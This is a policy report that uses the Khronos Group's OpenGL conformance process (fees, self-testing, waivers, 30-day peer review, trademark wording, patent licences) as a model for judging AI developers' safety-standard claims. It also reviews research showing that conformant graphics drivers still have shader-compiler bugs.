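# Trademark-licensed conformance claims for AI safety standards: what the OpenGL conformance model would and would not guarantee

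## What is a conformance claim, and why are claims about AI safety hard to check?

A conformance claim is a public statement that a named product or organisation meets a named version of a standard. Makers of plugs, toys, radios and water pipes routinely make such claims, and buyers rely on them because few can test the goods themselves. In computer graphics, an industry consortium called the Khronos Group uses trademark law to control one family of these claims. A company may call a graphics product "OpenGL conformant" only after the product has passed Khronos's tests and a review open to other companies. AI developers also claim to follow safety standards, but outsiders usually have far less evidence with which to check those claims.

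*ABC's of Conformity Assessment* (Carnahan and Phelps, 2018), a primer from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), uses a water pipe as an example. A standard is a set of agreed rules that a recognised body has approved for repeated use. The specification is the document that states what a product must do to meet the standard, such as what pressure a pipe must withstand. An implementation is a product built to follow that document, such as one maker's pipe. A conformance test puts a sample of the pipe under the stated pressure to see whether it holds, and the conformance test suite is the full official set of such tests. If the pipe passes, the maker may stamp it with the mark, a logo that trademark law protects and that its owner licenses only for pipes that pass.

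A requirement that a pipe hold a given pressure leaves the maker free to choose its material and diameter. If a standard instead requires copper of a given gauge, a steel pipe fails however well it holds water. Carnahan and Phelps prefer performance requirements where possible. *Standardizing Intelligence* (2025) separates standards that set target characteristics for products from those that govern processes and services. A management-system standard is of the second kind, because it covers how an organisation runs its processes. A waterworks could be certified for good management without anyone having pressure-tested its pipes.

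A conformance claim also covers only what the standard requires. Carnahan and Phelps give the example of a buyer who wants to know that a coffee pot is electrically safe. If the standard covers the cord but not the heating element, the buyer still does not know whether the pot is safe, even when it meets every requirement.

The word "conformant" has little meaning outside a particular scheme. The usual vocabulary comes from ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), which defines "conformity assessment" as, roughly, the demonstration that something fulfils stated requirements, but does not define "conformity" or cover "compliance". Khronos's trademark guidelines (2019) bar members from using "conformant", "compliant", "complies with" or even "supports" about a product until both the specification and the testing process are final, because before then "the precise meaning of 'conformant' is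 not defined". Under that rule, many statements about AI safety standards would be premature.

### Three ways of backing a claim

A test produces information about a product. Someone must then review the results and state that the product meets the requirements, and the value of that claim depends heavily on who makes it.

The cheapest arrangement is for the maker to declare conformance itself, after testing the product or paying a laboratory to test it. ISO/IEC count even an outsider's assessment as the maker's own if the outsider acts on the maker's behalf and under its control. An AI developer that brings in external testers but decides what they examine and what they publish could easily fall into this category.

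Carnahan and Phelps describe self-declaration as generally suited to cases where a faulty product would do little harm, where the law punishes false claims, or where someone can pull bad products off the market. AI safety standards fit these conditions poorly. People write them because they think the harm could be large, and once a developer has released a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) for anyone to download, nobody can recall every copy. Penalties could still deter some false claims, provided that an outsider can show a claim to be false.

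A customer or a competitor may do the checking instead. ISO/IEC call a check by someone with a user's interest in the product a second-party assessment. Such checkers include buyers, consumer groups, and regulators acting for consumers. Customers have good reason to be strict, though mostly about the properties they need. Competitors' checks are harder to classify, since ISO/IEC do not list competitors as a class. A rival is free of the maker's control and may have no use for the product, so on a literal reading its check could count as independent. But ISO/IEC distinguish independence from impartiality, and a rival has an obvious stake in the outcome.

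Khronos relies on such people. The maker runs the tests itself, and other companies in the scheme may then inspect the results and object. Khronos (2024) calls this step peer review in its conformance process document. Rivals know the technology and gain from catching a cheat, but they might also be lenient with one another because each will eventually have a product under review.

The remaining option is certification, in which the statement comes from a body that is independent of the maker and has no use for the product. The US government's Energy Star label for efficient appliances works this way. Carnahan and Phelps write that certification may give buyers more confidence than a declaration because the certifier has to be free of commercial pressure. In practice that freedom is partial, since certifiers have no interest in the sale but do have a financial interest in the assessment,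 according to a NIST presentation on secure software. That is one reason for accreditation, in which another body examines whether the certifier is competent and impartial.

### OpenGL and the need for drivers that behave alike

OpenGL is an interface between programs and graphics chips. Programs use its fixed set of commands to request a triangle, a texture or a light source, and a driver, usually supplied by the chip's maker, translates those commands for that particular chip. Silicon Graphics, an American workstation company, developed OpenGL from an in-house graphics library and released it in 1992. An industry consortium called the OpenGL Architecture Review Board was formed that year and governed the specification and the conformance tests, according to Khronos' *OpenGL Overview*. Its early members built expensive workstations and simulators; makers of cheap consumer chips, such as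 Nvidia and ATI, joined later. In July 2006 the board voted to transfer OpenGL to Khronos. Intel, Nvidia, ATI, Silicon Graphics and others had founded Khronos in 2000, according to Peddie's *Khronos has given us 25 years of stability*. The board's announcement, which DmitryKo reposted on the Beyond3D forum, cited shared rules on intellectual property and closer work with the group behind OpenGL ES, the version for phones. Khronos received the specification but not the name, which it uses under licence, from Silicon Graphics according to the adopters agreement of Khronos (2024), and from Hewlett Packard Enterprise according to a notice in one of Khronos's specifications.

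Software makers wanted to write a program once, so they needed every vendor's driver to behave alike. Segal (1994), one of OpenGL's designers, argued in *Completeness* that a feature that works on one machine should be present on all of them, because otherwise programmers have to remember which machine supports what. A weak machine might draw slowly, but "at least the intended image will eventually appear". A famous name and a public specification did not secure consistent behavior by themselves. When Khronos released new tests in 2013, which it described as the first formal suite since OpenGL 2.0, OpenGL had gone almost a decade without an up-to-date official suite. Device makers had been left to interpret a sometimes ambiguous specification for themselves. Smith (2013), in *Khronos @ SIGGRAPH 2013*, blamed the lack of current tests for "more uncertainty and bugs than anyone was comfortable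 with". Smith was a journalist reporting a general impression and gave no count of bugs, so the size of the damage is uncertain.

### Four questions for a claim about AI safety

Suppose an AI developer announces that its models comply with an industry safety standard. (The example is invented, but the wording is ordinary.) A programmer who reads that a certain driver conforms to OpenGL 4.6 knows which document the claim refers to, and can consult Khronos's public conformance pages. Someone who reads the AI developer's sentence would have to ask:

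1. Which version of the standard does the developer mean?
2. Which model does the claim cover?
3. Who checked?
4. What would count as a breach?

This report applies these four questions to every scheme that follows, whether for graphics drivers or AI. A scheme that leaves any of them unanswered may still be useful inside a company, but it does not give outsiders a claim they can check.

The version matters more in AI than it does for pipes because people use the word "standard" loosely. *Standardizing Intelligence* deliberately extends it beyond the output of formal standards bodies to frameworks, guidelines and checklists. That breadth is reasonable for a survey of the field, but it means that "our safety standard" may be a document the developer wrote and can rewrite. If a company amends its own rules in March and reports compliance in April, its claim may be true but is not very informative.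 Khronos avoids this problem by requiring each set of test results to include the version of the specification and the release date of the tests.

AI models are also harder to identify precisely than pipes, because a developer can retrain a model, change its standing instructions, connect it to new tools or alter the filters around it without changing the product name. Any of these changes may affect how it behaves. Workshops that the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University co-organised in 2022 led to a recommendation that US agencies set up processes for retesting AI systems as they change. Similarly, US rules for radio transmitters require certifiers to obtain samples from the supplier or the marketplace and check that they still conform, as Carnahan and Phelps explain. An AI claim would need at least an identifier for the exact model and configuration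 tested, and a rule for when a changed system counts as a new one.

If an announcement does not mention an outside assessor, it is sensible to assume that the developer checked its own claim. Readers also learn little from "we tested the model" unless the developer names the test. Developers' testing for extreme risks is voluntary and lacks standardised coordination, according to *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* from the ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency, so two companies using the same words may have run quite different tests.

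The breach is probably the hardest of the four. A pipe that bursts below the stated pressure has clearly failed. But as the ITU points out, AI developers' tests often look for dangerous capabilities that the developer hopes not to find, such as help with building weapons, and do not verify that the system is safe or reliable. A clean result then depends on how hard the testers looked, so a developer can pass by searching badly unless the standard specifies the method and the amount of effort.

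Some proposed safety standards regulate what a developer does rather than describe a product. *Safety standards*, an online essay on AI regulation, defines a safety standard as a policy that imposes obligations on a developer once its AI system meets a condition that tracks the system's properties. In the essay's example, a developer whose system is capable of autonomous replication must spend at least 5% of the training costs on information-security audits, over one month, before deploying it. For a model that cost $100 million to train, that is $5 million, and spending $4 million would be a breach. But outsiders cannot see the accounts, and the obligation begins only if someone decides that the system can replicate by itself. A developer that judges its model incapable of this has no obligation to fund the audits and can truthfully report full compliance. Even a precisely worded claim is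 therefore checkable only if outsiders can see the evidence and someone other than the developer can settle whether the condition applies.

Nobody appears to have published a proposal to copy the Khronos scheme for AI safety, but there are related ideas. *Liability for misuse of models* describes a plan by the policy writer Dean Ball for a government commission to license private bodies that would set standards and certify AI developers. The commission's authority would come from legislation, whereas Khronos relies on contracts and a trademark. CSET recommended a study to inform the choice of accreditation bodies, which would ensure that certifiers judge AI standards consistently. Peddie expects Khronos itself to take on AI-related standards, but the concern is the crowded market for AI processors, not the safety of models.

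The case for applying the OpenGL model to AI safety is therefore an argument by analogy, and it looks stronger for some of the four questions than for others. The owner of a mark can require any company that wants to use it to provide version numbers and model identifiers. Rival developers could review each other's results if they agreed to share them. But how clearly anyone could define a breach depends on how far safety requirements have right answers, as drawing a triangle does, and a trademark licence cannot supply those answers if the standard lacks them.

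## How does a graphics product earn the right to be called OpenGL conformant?

A company that wants to call its graphics driver OpenGL conformant signs an agreement with Khronos, pays a fee, runs Khronos's tests on its own machines and uploads the results. Other companies then have 30 days to object. If no objection succeeds, the company may use the OpenGL name and logo on the product. The rules are in three documents: a conformance process document, an adopters agreement and a set of trademark guidelines. Khronos often revises the process document, and version 31, from August 2024, appears to be current.

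### Signing up and paying

A company becomes an adopter by signing the Khronos adopters agreement, issued in April 2024 (Khronos Group, 2024). The agreement includes a licence to use the test software, a licence to use the trademarks on products that conform, and an optional patent licence. In signing, the company promises to follow the process document before it claims or implies that any product conforms.

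An adopter need not be a member of Khronos, though members pay less. For OpenGL 3.2 to 4.6, the fee is $45,000 for members and $60,000 for non-members, according to Khronos Group's process document (2024). Stopping at version 4.5 lowers the fee to $25,000 for members and $30,000 for non-members. Adopters pay once, with no refunds, and can make any number of submissions for any version up to the one they paid for. (Vulkan, Khronos's newer graphics interface, works by subscription, and an adopter whose subscription lapses can make no new submissions.) Because an OpenGL adopter pays the same whether its drivers pass or fail, Khronos has less reason to be lenient than a certifier that charges by the job, though it still needs companies to keep signing up.

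A fee of this size could easily shut out the volunteers who write open-source drivers, so Khronos has accepted the X.Org Foundation, a non-profit that supports open-source graphics software, as an adopter free of charge. Members of the foundation can submit results through it for community-backed, open-source drivers if its board approves. If a submission succeeds, X.Org receives the trademark and patent licences. A hardware maker that wants those licences for itself has to become an adopter and submit under its own name, even if it ships the same code.

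So the right to the name belongs to a particular adopter for particular products, and it does not transfer with the source code. Mesa's *Conformance Testing* explains that Mesa, a large collection of open-source drivers, has no certificate as a project. Individual driver teams submit results for specific hardware on a specific operating system, so anyone checking whether a Mesa driver conforms has to look up that combination in Khronos's list.

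### Running the tests

The adopter does the testing. Khronos Group's *OpenGL and OpenGL ES 2.0/3.X Conformance Test Instructions* list five steps: adapting the test program to the machine, running it, fixing the driver until it passes, assembling the logs and supporting files, and uploading them. Khronos does not help adapt the tests. An adopter may hire a subcontractor, and the Khronos board can waive the subcontractor's fee and agree not to reveal the subcontractor's identity to other members.

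Each test produces a verdict such as pass, fail, "not supported" or a warning about quality or compatibility. Only a fail counts against the driver, and a single one makes the whole run fail. *How to launch Khronos OpenGLES conformance tests*, a guide from the chip maker STMicroelectronics, shows a sample run for OpenGL ES, the phone version of OpenGL. The device passed 13,786 of 13,957 tests and failed 11, so the overall verdict was "FAILED". The other 160 tests ended in warnings or "not supported". The run would have succeeded if the device had passed the 11 failed tests, even with those 160 results unchanged, so a conformant driver has failed no test but may not have passed them all.

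Khronos used to be less strict. For OpenGL ES 1.1 tests released before November 2008, a driver had to pass every test in several named groups, but it could fail up to seven tests in the other groups at any one "path level" of the suite. Two conformant phones could therefore have different faults. Under the current rule, "conformant" has a more uniform meaning, at least for the behaviour that the tests cover.

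Since January 2017 Khronos has published the main body of tests as open source. Piers Daniell of Nvidia, who chaired the OpenGL working group, said developers could now fix faults in the tests directly and contribute new ones, as reported in Computer Graphics World's *Khronos Places OpenGL & OpenGL ES Conformance Tests Into Open Source*. Outsiders with enough programming skill can also download the tests and run them on a driver they have bought to see whether it fails.

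Outsiders can find a failure in the public tests, but they cannot confirm that a product passes every required test. An OpenGL submission must also include results from confidential tests that only adopters can download. Khronos dropped this requirement for OpenGL ES starting with version 3.2.4.0 of its tests, but kept it for OpenGL.

### When the test is wrong

Adopters may not alter a test to get round a bug or limitation in their own driver. But some tests are themselves faulty. Khronos Group counts a test as faulty if it clearly misbehaves, for instance by crashing or corrupting memory, or if it requires something that contradicts or goes beyond the specification.

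Under the process document, an adopter that finds such a fault changes the test's code and submits a waiver, a written statement that identifies the suspected bug and the change made to fix it. That document alone would let a company change a test first and justify the change afterwards, but the test instructions are stricter. Under them, an adopter can use a bug fix in a submission only after the maintainers of the official tests have accepted and merged it. This was customary before Khronos Group made it a requirement. Any other change needs a waiver, which the adopter requests by filing a report in Khronos's bug tracker that names the affected tests and links to the proposed change.

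Waivers exist because the specification, not the test suite, defines what a driver must do, though lax reviewers could let waivers become a loophole. An engineer who thinks a test is too demanding can point to a sentence in the specification, and other engineers can read it and disagree. If a scheme's standard were too vague to settle such an argument, it would have to treat its tests as infallible or let companies bargain over them.

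### The submission

When the driver passes, the adopter uploads a package of files. The process document requires the version of the specification, the release date of the tests, any waivers, any changed test code, the files used to build the tests, and a list of the products that the adopter certifies as covered. The test instructions also require the result logs. The adopter warrants that the package is accurate to the best of its knowledge.

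A submission can fail because of a formatting mistake in its paperwork. Rosenzweig, a driver developer, wrote instructions for people testing an open-source driver on computers with Apple chips. The instructions tell testers to write the record of code changes straight to a file, because pasting it from the screen "will fail conformance", as the team had learned "the hard way". Such a mistake has no bearing on how well the driver renders graphics, but a fixed format makes it much easier for other companies to compare what was tested with the official release.

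The list of products is less reliable at this stage than the version number, because the adopter writes the list and the reviewers have to notice if it includes products it shouldn't.

### Thirty days of review

Uploading a submission starts the review period and sends an email to all adopters and to the working group that controls the specification. Any adopter may inspect the submission, and so may any Khronos member that has signed a licence for the test source code. The Khronos membership agreement lets members decline that licence.

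A reviewer can object that the results do not meet the passing criteria, that the company reported them incorrectly, or that it made improper changes to the tests. A reviewer can also object to an invalid combination of test and rule versions, a bug in the tests that materially affected the outcome, or a product list that includes products the tested driver does not represent. The vaguest ground is the "inappropriate promotion of back doors and non-conformance" against the spirit of the process or the interests of the specification. This would probably cover a driver that recognised the tests and behaved differently while they ran, though Khronos Group do not give that example. The list is open-ended, so reviewers can raise other kinds of objections.

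Once someone objects, the working group appoints a committee of at least five reviewers, none of them from the company that made the submission. One reviewer explains the problem to the company. If the company agrees, it can upload a correction, which restarts the review period. If it disagrees, the committee decides by majority vote whether the submission needs correcting. The process document defines a majority as 50% or more, so three members of a six-member committee could require a correction.

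A company that thinks the objection is wrong can ask the Khronos board for a final decision, and the review stays open until the board has voted. The board consists of Khronos's "promoter" members, which are companies in the industry. Khronos keeps the submitter off the review committee, but the process document has no such rule for the board.

If the committee neither resolves the objection nor extends the review period before time runs out, the submission passes. The committee can ask for more time if the company is slow to respond or the matter is difficult, but it must tell the board immediately, and the board can change the length of the extension. Delay therefore favours the submitter, even though a tied vote favours the objector. Passing submissions by default is meant to stop rivals from holding up a product launch just by raising a complaint and leaving it unresolved, but it also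 means that a driver can become conformant while a complaint against it is still unanswered.

A driver can also pass without close review, because the process document gives reviewers the right to inspect a submission but does not require them to. According to the test instructions, a committee will examine each submission, but the process document requires a committee only if someone objects or the working group wants one. The working group may also vote at any point to waive the rest of the 30 days and declare the submission conformant.

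How much the review adds to self-testing therefore depends on whether competitors examine the submissions. They have the expertise to do so, since engineers from Nvidia, Intel, AMD, ARM, Apple and Qualcomm are among those credited with building the tests. But the documents contain no figures on how many submissions draw objections or how many fail, so we can safely say only that the maker tested its own driver and that competitors had the opportunity to review the results.

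### What a pass covers

The tested driver is one piece of software on one machine, but a company usually wants to sell many variations of it. The Khronos Group therefore sets conditions that a product must meet to count as covered.

- The product must use the identical rendering pipeline, meaning the same driver binaries (the compiled program files) and the same hardware path to the display. New versions also qualify if they "do not cause any previously passing test to fail".
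- It must run on the same major version of the same operating system. Minor updates qualify on the same condition about previously passing tests.
- It must offer the same display configurations as the tested product, or a subset of them. The screen resolution may differ.

Khronos has stricter terms for layered implementations, which translate OpenGL commands into another graphics interface, such as Vulkan, instead of driving the chip directly. The software has to be built from the same source. Each operating system also needs successful submissions on at least two independent versions of the underlying interface, from different vendors where these exist. At least one must use graphics hardware. This makes sense because a layer that works on one vendor's driver could still fail on another's.

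An adopter files a submission update to add a product to an existing pass. A different adopter that builds the conformant driver into its own product can file a reference submission, which points to the original results. Each type of submission has a seven-day review period. A laptop maker, for example, would not have to repeat tests that the graphics chip maker had already run, but it would have to sign up as an adopter.

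The rule for new driver versions is practical, because vendors update drivers often and a full review of each release would be slow. The process document requires that no previously passing test fail, but it does not require an adopter to upload new results each time it changes the driver of a product already on the list. The rule therefore relies heavily on vendors, who in most cases will be the ones rerunning the tests to check that the condition still holds.

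Khronos can add tests, tighten the passing criteria or rewrite the process without affecting the status of products that have already passed or are under review at the time. It can also withdraw an old version of the OpenGL tests once a newer version has been available for at least 180 days and it has given at least 180 days' notice, but withdrawal only blocks new submissions. Khronos Group (2021) announced the withdrawal of one series of Vulkan tests, citing the better quality and coverage of later releases, and products that had passed the older tests were unaffected.

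A pass stays valid when the tests change, which gives companies certainty. Few would print a logo on a million boxes if next year's tests could make it false. The disadvantage for buyers is that two drivers may both conform to OpenGL 4.6 even though one passed an earlier, much weaker set of tests. New versions of that driver only have to keep passing the original tests, so buyers need to know when a driver first passed to understand what its conformance claim means.

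### What the company may say, and what others can see

The trademark guidelines tie the wording of an advertisement to the stage that the product has reached. Khronos allow the following once a specification and its tests are public:

| Stage | Use of the mark | Wording |
|---|---|---|
| Before submission | Name in text, or a special "Prototype" logo | "expected to pass the Khronos Conformance Process" |
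| During review | Name in text and the full logo | "has been submitted to, and expected to pass" the process |
| After passing | Name in text and the full logo | "conformant with", "compliant with", "complies with", "supports" or "full implementation of" the specification |

In the first two stages the company must also say that the product is based on a published Khronos specification and direct readers to Khronos's conformance web page. It may put all of this in a clearly indicated, readable footnote. So a product can carry the full logo before it has passed, and a shopper who sees the logo but misses the footnote cannot tell it from a product that has passed.

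Khronos has separate wording for products that are ready before the tests are. It released OpenGL 4.6 in summer 2017 but did not open its adopters programme until the following February, according to Computer Graphics World's *Khronos Launches OpenGL 4.6 Adopters Program* (2018). Under the present guidelines, a member that had finished a driver during such a gap could say only that it expected the driver to pass when the process became available.

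The guidelines also apply to companies that define platforms, such as operating system makers. A company that names a Khronos specification in its platform's requirements must become an adopter and make Khronos conformance part of its own certification procedure. Authors and teachers have more freedom. A publisher can put a Khronos logo on the cover of a programming book without passing any test, because the logo does not refer to a particular product.

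After a product passes, Khronos may list it publicly. Under the adopters agreement, Khronos may not otherwise comment publicly on the product without the company's written approval. Reviewers can examine the submitted test results, but these remain confidential from the public. Buyers can learn from the list that a product passed, but not whether a reviewer objected or how an objection ended.

Khronos chooses that secrecy for OpenGL but not for all its standards. For WebGL, which brings this kind of graphics to web browsers, Khronos asks browser makers to submit their results as a proposed change to a repository on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. For OpenGL, an outsider who distrusts a listing has to buy the product and run the public tests. That is feasible for a graphics card but would be much harder for an AI system that its developer kept in-house.

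### The patent licence

Conformance also brings protection against some patent claims, and this protection may matter more to a company's lawyers than the logo does. An adopter that accepts the reciprocal patent licence gives other participants royalty-free use of any of its patents that a product must infringe to follow the specification. In return, it receives the same from every member and adopter that has made the same commitment. Non-members can decline the licence and still use the mark, while members' terms depend on their membership agreements.

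Under the adopters agreement, the licence applies only while, and only to the extent that, the adopter's products conform. A company whose driver stops conforming could lose both the right to the name and its defence against a competitor's patent suit. The licence also covers only the portions of a product that comply fully with the specification, a stricter condition than passing a finite set of tests. In principle, a driver could pass every test and still have a faulty feature that the licence does not cover. Another clause lets a patent holder suspend its licence to any participant that sues it over patents within the scheme.

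An adopter may leave the agreement at any time and keep using the marks on conformant products it has already submitted, and patent licences already granted continue. An adopter that breaches the agreement has 30 days to fix the breach. If Khronos then ends the agreement because of the breach, the adopter loses the right to use the marks even on those products. Trademark law, not this agreement, determines what Khronos could do about a company that never signed.

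### The same words without a test

Khronos also publishes file formats, which define how programs store data such as 3D models, and its conformance rules for these are far looser. Under the legal terms of Khronos Group (2020), a company that registers as a file-format adopter must use its best efforts to follow the specification, and its product must substantially comply. Khronos then treats the product as having passed the conformance process, although these terms don't require test results or review by other companies.

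Such a product may carry the logo and the statement that it is "conformant with" the format. The same wording is used for an OpenGL driver that has passed thousands of tests and a month-long objection period. Khronos can end the licence for any reasonable reason, which gives it some control over abuse, but a buyer who knows only the word "conformant" cannot tell which kind of scheme the product went through. An AI developer that promised best efforts and substantial compliance with a safety standard would be making the file-format kind of claim, even if it benefited from the prestige of the OpenGL kind.

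Khronos has stricter rules than OpenGL's in its certification programme for software that displays 3D products in online shops. The agreement requires a company to wait for Khronos to confirm that its product has passed before claiming or implying certification, and it lasts only while the company keeps paying its dues. An OpenGL adopter pays once and can use the logo during the review.

### One driver from first test to later update

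Suppose Larch, a fictional chip maker that is not a Khronos member, has written an OpenGL 4.6 driver for a graphics card called the L1. In January it signs the adopters agreement and pays $60,000. Its engineers download the public and confidential tests and adapt them to the version of Linux the card runs on. In the first run, which starts in February, the driver fails 52 tests.

Fifty of the failures are Larch's own bugs, which its engineers fix. The other two come from tests that require more numerical precision than the specification does. Larch reports the fault and proposes a correction, which the maintainers merge into the official tests. Larch then applies the merged correction to its own copy. In April the driver finishes a full run with no failures.

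Larch uploads its submission on 2 May and lists two products, the L1 and a cheaper card called the L1 Mini. The review is due to end on 1 June. Until then Larch may print the OpenGL logo on the boxes, with the statement that it has submitted the product and expects it to pass.

On 20 May an engineer at a rival firm objects that the Mini's driver uses a different compiler to translate programs for the chip, so its pipeline is not identical to the L1's. The working group appoints a committee of five, but Larch accepts the objection without a vote. It removes the Mini from the list and uploads a correction on 25 May, which restarts the 30 days. Nobody else objects, and the L1 passes on 24 June. Larch can now advertise it as "conformant with OpenGL 4.6", and Khronos can add it to the public list. The Mini needs its own submission, which requires more engineering time but no further fee.

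In September Larch releases a faster version of the driver, version 1.1. Larch reruns the tests, finds that everything that passed before still passes, and keeps using the mark without uploading anything. In November it launches the L1 Plus, which has the same pipeline, operating system and display configurations. It files a submission update, and the new card joins the list after seven days.

The following spring, Khronos publishes a new test that Larch's driver fails. The L1 and the L1 Plus keep their status because they passed the tests that applied at the time. Larch doesn't have to fix the bug.

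Then Larch rushes out version 1.2 to fix a problem with a popular game, and the change makes the driver fail a test it used to pass. Cards that run version 1.2 no longer meet the conditions for using the mark, and if Larch took the patent licence, its patent protection for those cards is now in doubt. But the listing was for the L1, which is still on sale under the same name. Unless Larch reruns the tests, or a competitor or customer does so and complains, neither Khronos nor the buyer will know about the failure.

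## What can still be wrong with a graphics driver that has passed?

Version 1.2 of Larch's driver failed a test that earlier versions had passed. But the version Larch submitted in May could have been faulty too, even though it passed every test and Larch followed every rule. A conformant driver can still crash or draw the wrong picture when a program does something the tests don't cover.

### What a pass establishes

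A pass shows that the functions the tests call exist on the tested machine and give acceptable output for the inputs the tests use. Programmers can therefore expect a feature in the specification to be present and to work in ordinary cases. The suites are large. *Putting Randomized Compiler Testing into Production* (Donaldson, Evrard and Thomson, 2020) counts over 550,000 tests in the official suite for Vulkan, which Khronos develops in the same public repository as the OpenGL tests. The paper describes the suite as a minimum quality standard, and most of the suite's tests try one feature at a time.

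Much of the remaining risk lies in shaders, the small programs that run on a graphics chip. A typical shader computes the colour of each pixel in a scene. The driver's compiler translates shaders into the chip's own instructions while the game or web page is running. A game studio cannot check every translation in advance, because the player's driver may not exist yet when the game goes on sale.

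No finite test suite can cover all shaders, since there is no limit to how long a shader can be. Even one short shader that takes two 32-bit numbers has 2^64 possible inputs, and a machine that tried a billion per second would need almost 600 years to test them all. Testers have to pick a sample and assume that the driver handles the rest similarly. That assumption is least reliable where features interact, because a compiler may handle a loop and a conditional correctly on their own but compile them incorrectly when one is inside the other.

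Testers also need a test oracle, a way to decide whether an output is right. Many shaders have no single right image, because the specification of OpenGL's shading language leaves rounding partly open and lets compilers reorder arithmetic for speed. Two correct drivers can therefore produce slightly different colours. Donaldson, Evrard and colleagues (2017), in *Automated Testing of Graphics Shader Compilers*, concluded that nobody could write a suite that worked on every platform and also checked images rigorously. They found that the test suites of the time mostly checked whether features were supported and did "little to check what is actually rendered". An official test often has to accept a range of results, even in graphics, where right answers look easy to define.

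### Finding faults without knowing the right image

Donaldson and colleagues worked around the missing oracle with metamorphic testing, which compares outputs that ought to match. Suppose you have a program that computes sines but no table to check it against. You still know that sin(−x) = −sin(x), so if the program breaks that rule, it is wrong. Passing this check doesn't show that the program is correct, because a program that always returns 0 would also pass.

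For a shader P, the researchers made a variant T(P) that was written differently but had the same meaning. They then ran both on the same driver and checked that

image(P) ≈ image(T(P)),

where ≈ allows for small rounding differences. Since each driver was compared only with itself, differences between vendors didn't matter.

The GLFuzz tool could rewrite a shader in six ways, such as inserting code that never runs or wrapping a statement in a loop that runs exactly once. A good compiler would delete code it could identify as pointless, so GLFuzz made the inserted conditions depend on a value that the program supplies only at run time. When a rewritten shader's image differed enough from the original's, the tool undid its changes a few at a time until it had a minimal set that still caused the difference.

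The team took 100 shaders from a website where enthusiasts share their work. From each shader, they generated 100 variants for desktop computers, 100 for web browsers and 100 for Android devices, or 30,000 in total. They then tested 17 combinations of chip and driver from AMD, Apple, ARM, Imagination Technologies, Intel, Nvidia and Qualcomm.

All 17 had faults. One Nvidia driver correctly drew a red image from a short shader, but drew it green after the researchers added two statements that could never run. Nvidia traced this to a hidden bug in the part of the compiler that simplifies the program's flow. Including a little extra testing on other drivers, Donaldson and colleagues logged 71 issues and judged 64 of them genuine:

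| Kind of fault | Number |
|---|---|
| Wrong image | 33 |
| Error when compiling the shader | 20 |
| Crash, freeze or restart of the system | 6 |
| Possible leak of private data | 4 |
| Shader that never finishes | 1 |

Some of these bugs were serious. On a Samsung Galaxy S6 with an ARM chip, a malicious web page could capture what was in the user's other browser tabs, and in the researchers' demonstration it captured part of a bank's website. On a Windows machine with an AMD chip, just visiting a web page could crash the whole system. ARM and AMD fixed these bugs.

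Every vendor confirmed and fixed at least one bug. By the time of publication, the researchers had checked 20 fixes in newer drivers. Another 13 bugs had disappeared in newer versions, but the researchers could not tell whether the vendor had fixed them or some other change had hidden them. Qualcomm reproduced a bug that made an HTC phone restart but declined to fix it because the phone was too old. ARM had already fixed one bug that produced a wrong image, but the Galaxy S6 still used an older driver without the fix. A buyer therefore needs the exact driver version as well as the chip's name to know whether a bug affects a phone.

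These numbers don't measure how often ordinary users see a fault, because the variants were designed to provoke mistakes. The image comparison was also imperfect. Three people reviewed 975 pairs of images that the tool had flagged, and at least two of them judged 407 of the pairs identical. They disagreed about 123 pairs, roughly one in eight, which suggests that it is hard to decide when a picture is wrong.

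The 2017 study lists the version of most of the drivers but not whether each had passed Khronos's process. It is good evidence that drivers on sale had many faults, but it doesn't show how many of those drivers were officially conformant.

### Faults in conformant drivers

The later work at Google is more direct evidence. After Google bought their company in 2018, the researchers began using their tool, renamed GraphicsFuzz, to improve the official Vulkan suite. Donaldson and colleagues reasoned that a bug in a conformant Vulkan driver reveals a gap in the suite, since the driver passed despite the bug. They set up a process to find such bugs, shorten the shader that triggers each one until a person can read it, and submit that shader as a new official test.

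In about 18 months this added 122 tests for bugs in drivers and related tools. The driver bugs affected both mobile and desktop products. In one case, a shader that calculated a power and then ignored the answer crashed the compiler on a popular Android device. In another, AMD's compiler crashed because of a bug in LLVM, compiler software that many other products also use.

Donaldson and colleagues don't list the affected drivers with their conformance status, so the 122 tests are not a count of faults in conformant drivers. One named driver that may have been both conformant and faulty is SwiftShader, Google's version of Vulkan that runs on an ordinary processor. *Industrial Deployment of Compiler Fuzzing Techniques for Two GPU Shading Languages* (Donaldson, Clayton and colleagues, 2023) calls it conformant, and a demonstration package, *Putting Randomized Compiler Testing into Production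 (Artifact)* (Donaldson, Evrard and Thomson, 2020), finds four bugs in it. It is unclear whether the version in the package had passed the conformance tests.

The team added another 113 tests to fill gaps in coverage (the share of behaviour that a set of tests exercises). They recorded which lines of SwiftShader's code ran during the official suite and which ran during, for example, 24 hours of random shaders. If a line ran only with the random shaders, a legitimate program could reach it but the suite never did. They then made the driver crash at such a line, so that the tool would automatically shrink the shader to the smallest one that still reached it.

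A test can reach a line of code without checking that it works. One of the generated shaders multiplied two vectors in a way that should give exactly zero. The simplest official test would have run this calculation and painted the screen red whatever the answer, so a driver could have got it wrong and passed. A second version, which used the answer as the green part of the colour, was better, but a wrong negative answer would still have produced red because drivers raise negative colours to zero. In the final version, the shader painted red only if the answer was exactly zero. The first two versions would have raised the coverage figure just as much but missed some or all of the errors.

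New tests apply only to later submissions, and a driver that passes a new test may still have the bug that the test targets, in a form it doesn't trigger.

### Why the official suite stays fixed

Random testing finds many bugs, and Donaldson and colleagues considered proposing to Khronos that every driver should have to pass a fresh batch of random shaders before it can use the mark. They quickly dropped the idea. Driver makers want a fixed number of tests that give the same result each time, and a mistake in the random generator could also fail a good driver.

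The second worry was justified. The team once mistook correct behaviour in SwiftShader for a bug. GraphicsFuzz had divided a number by an expression that should have equalled 1, but the specification's rounding rules allowed the expression to be slightly larger. A condition in the shader that should have held whenever a counter reached a multiple of 32 then stopped holding, and the image changed a lot.

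Tests written in the usual way can be wrong too. An error report from the team led engineers to an illegal arrangement of loops in SPIR-V, the format in which Vulkan programs pass shaders to a driver. The official checking tool had missed it, and the specification didn't state the rule very clearly. The same illegal arrangement appeared in 55 existing conformance tests, which the maintainers corrected in several releases of the suite. In principle, a driver could have failed one of those tests without breaking the specification.

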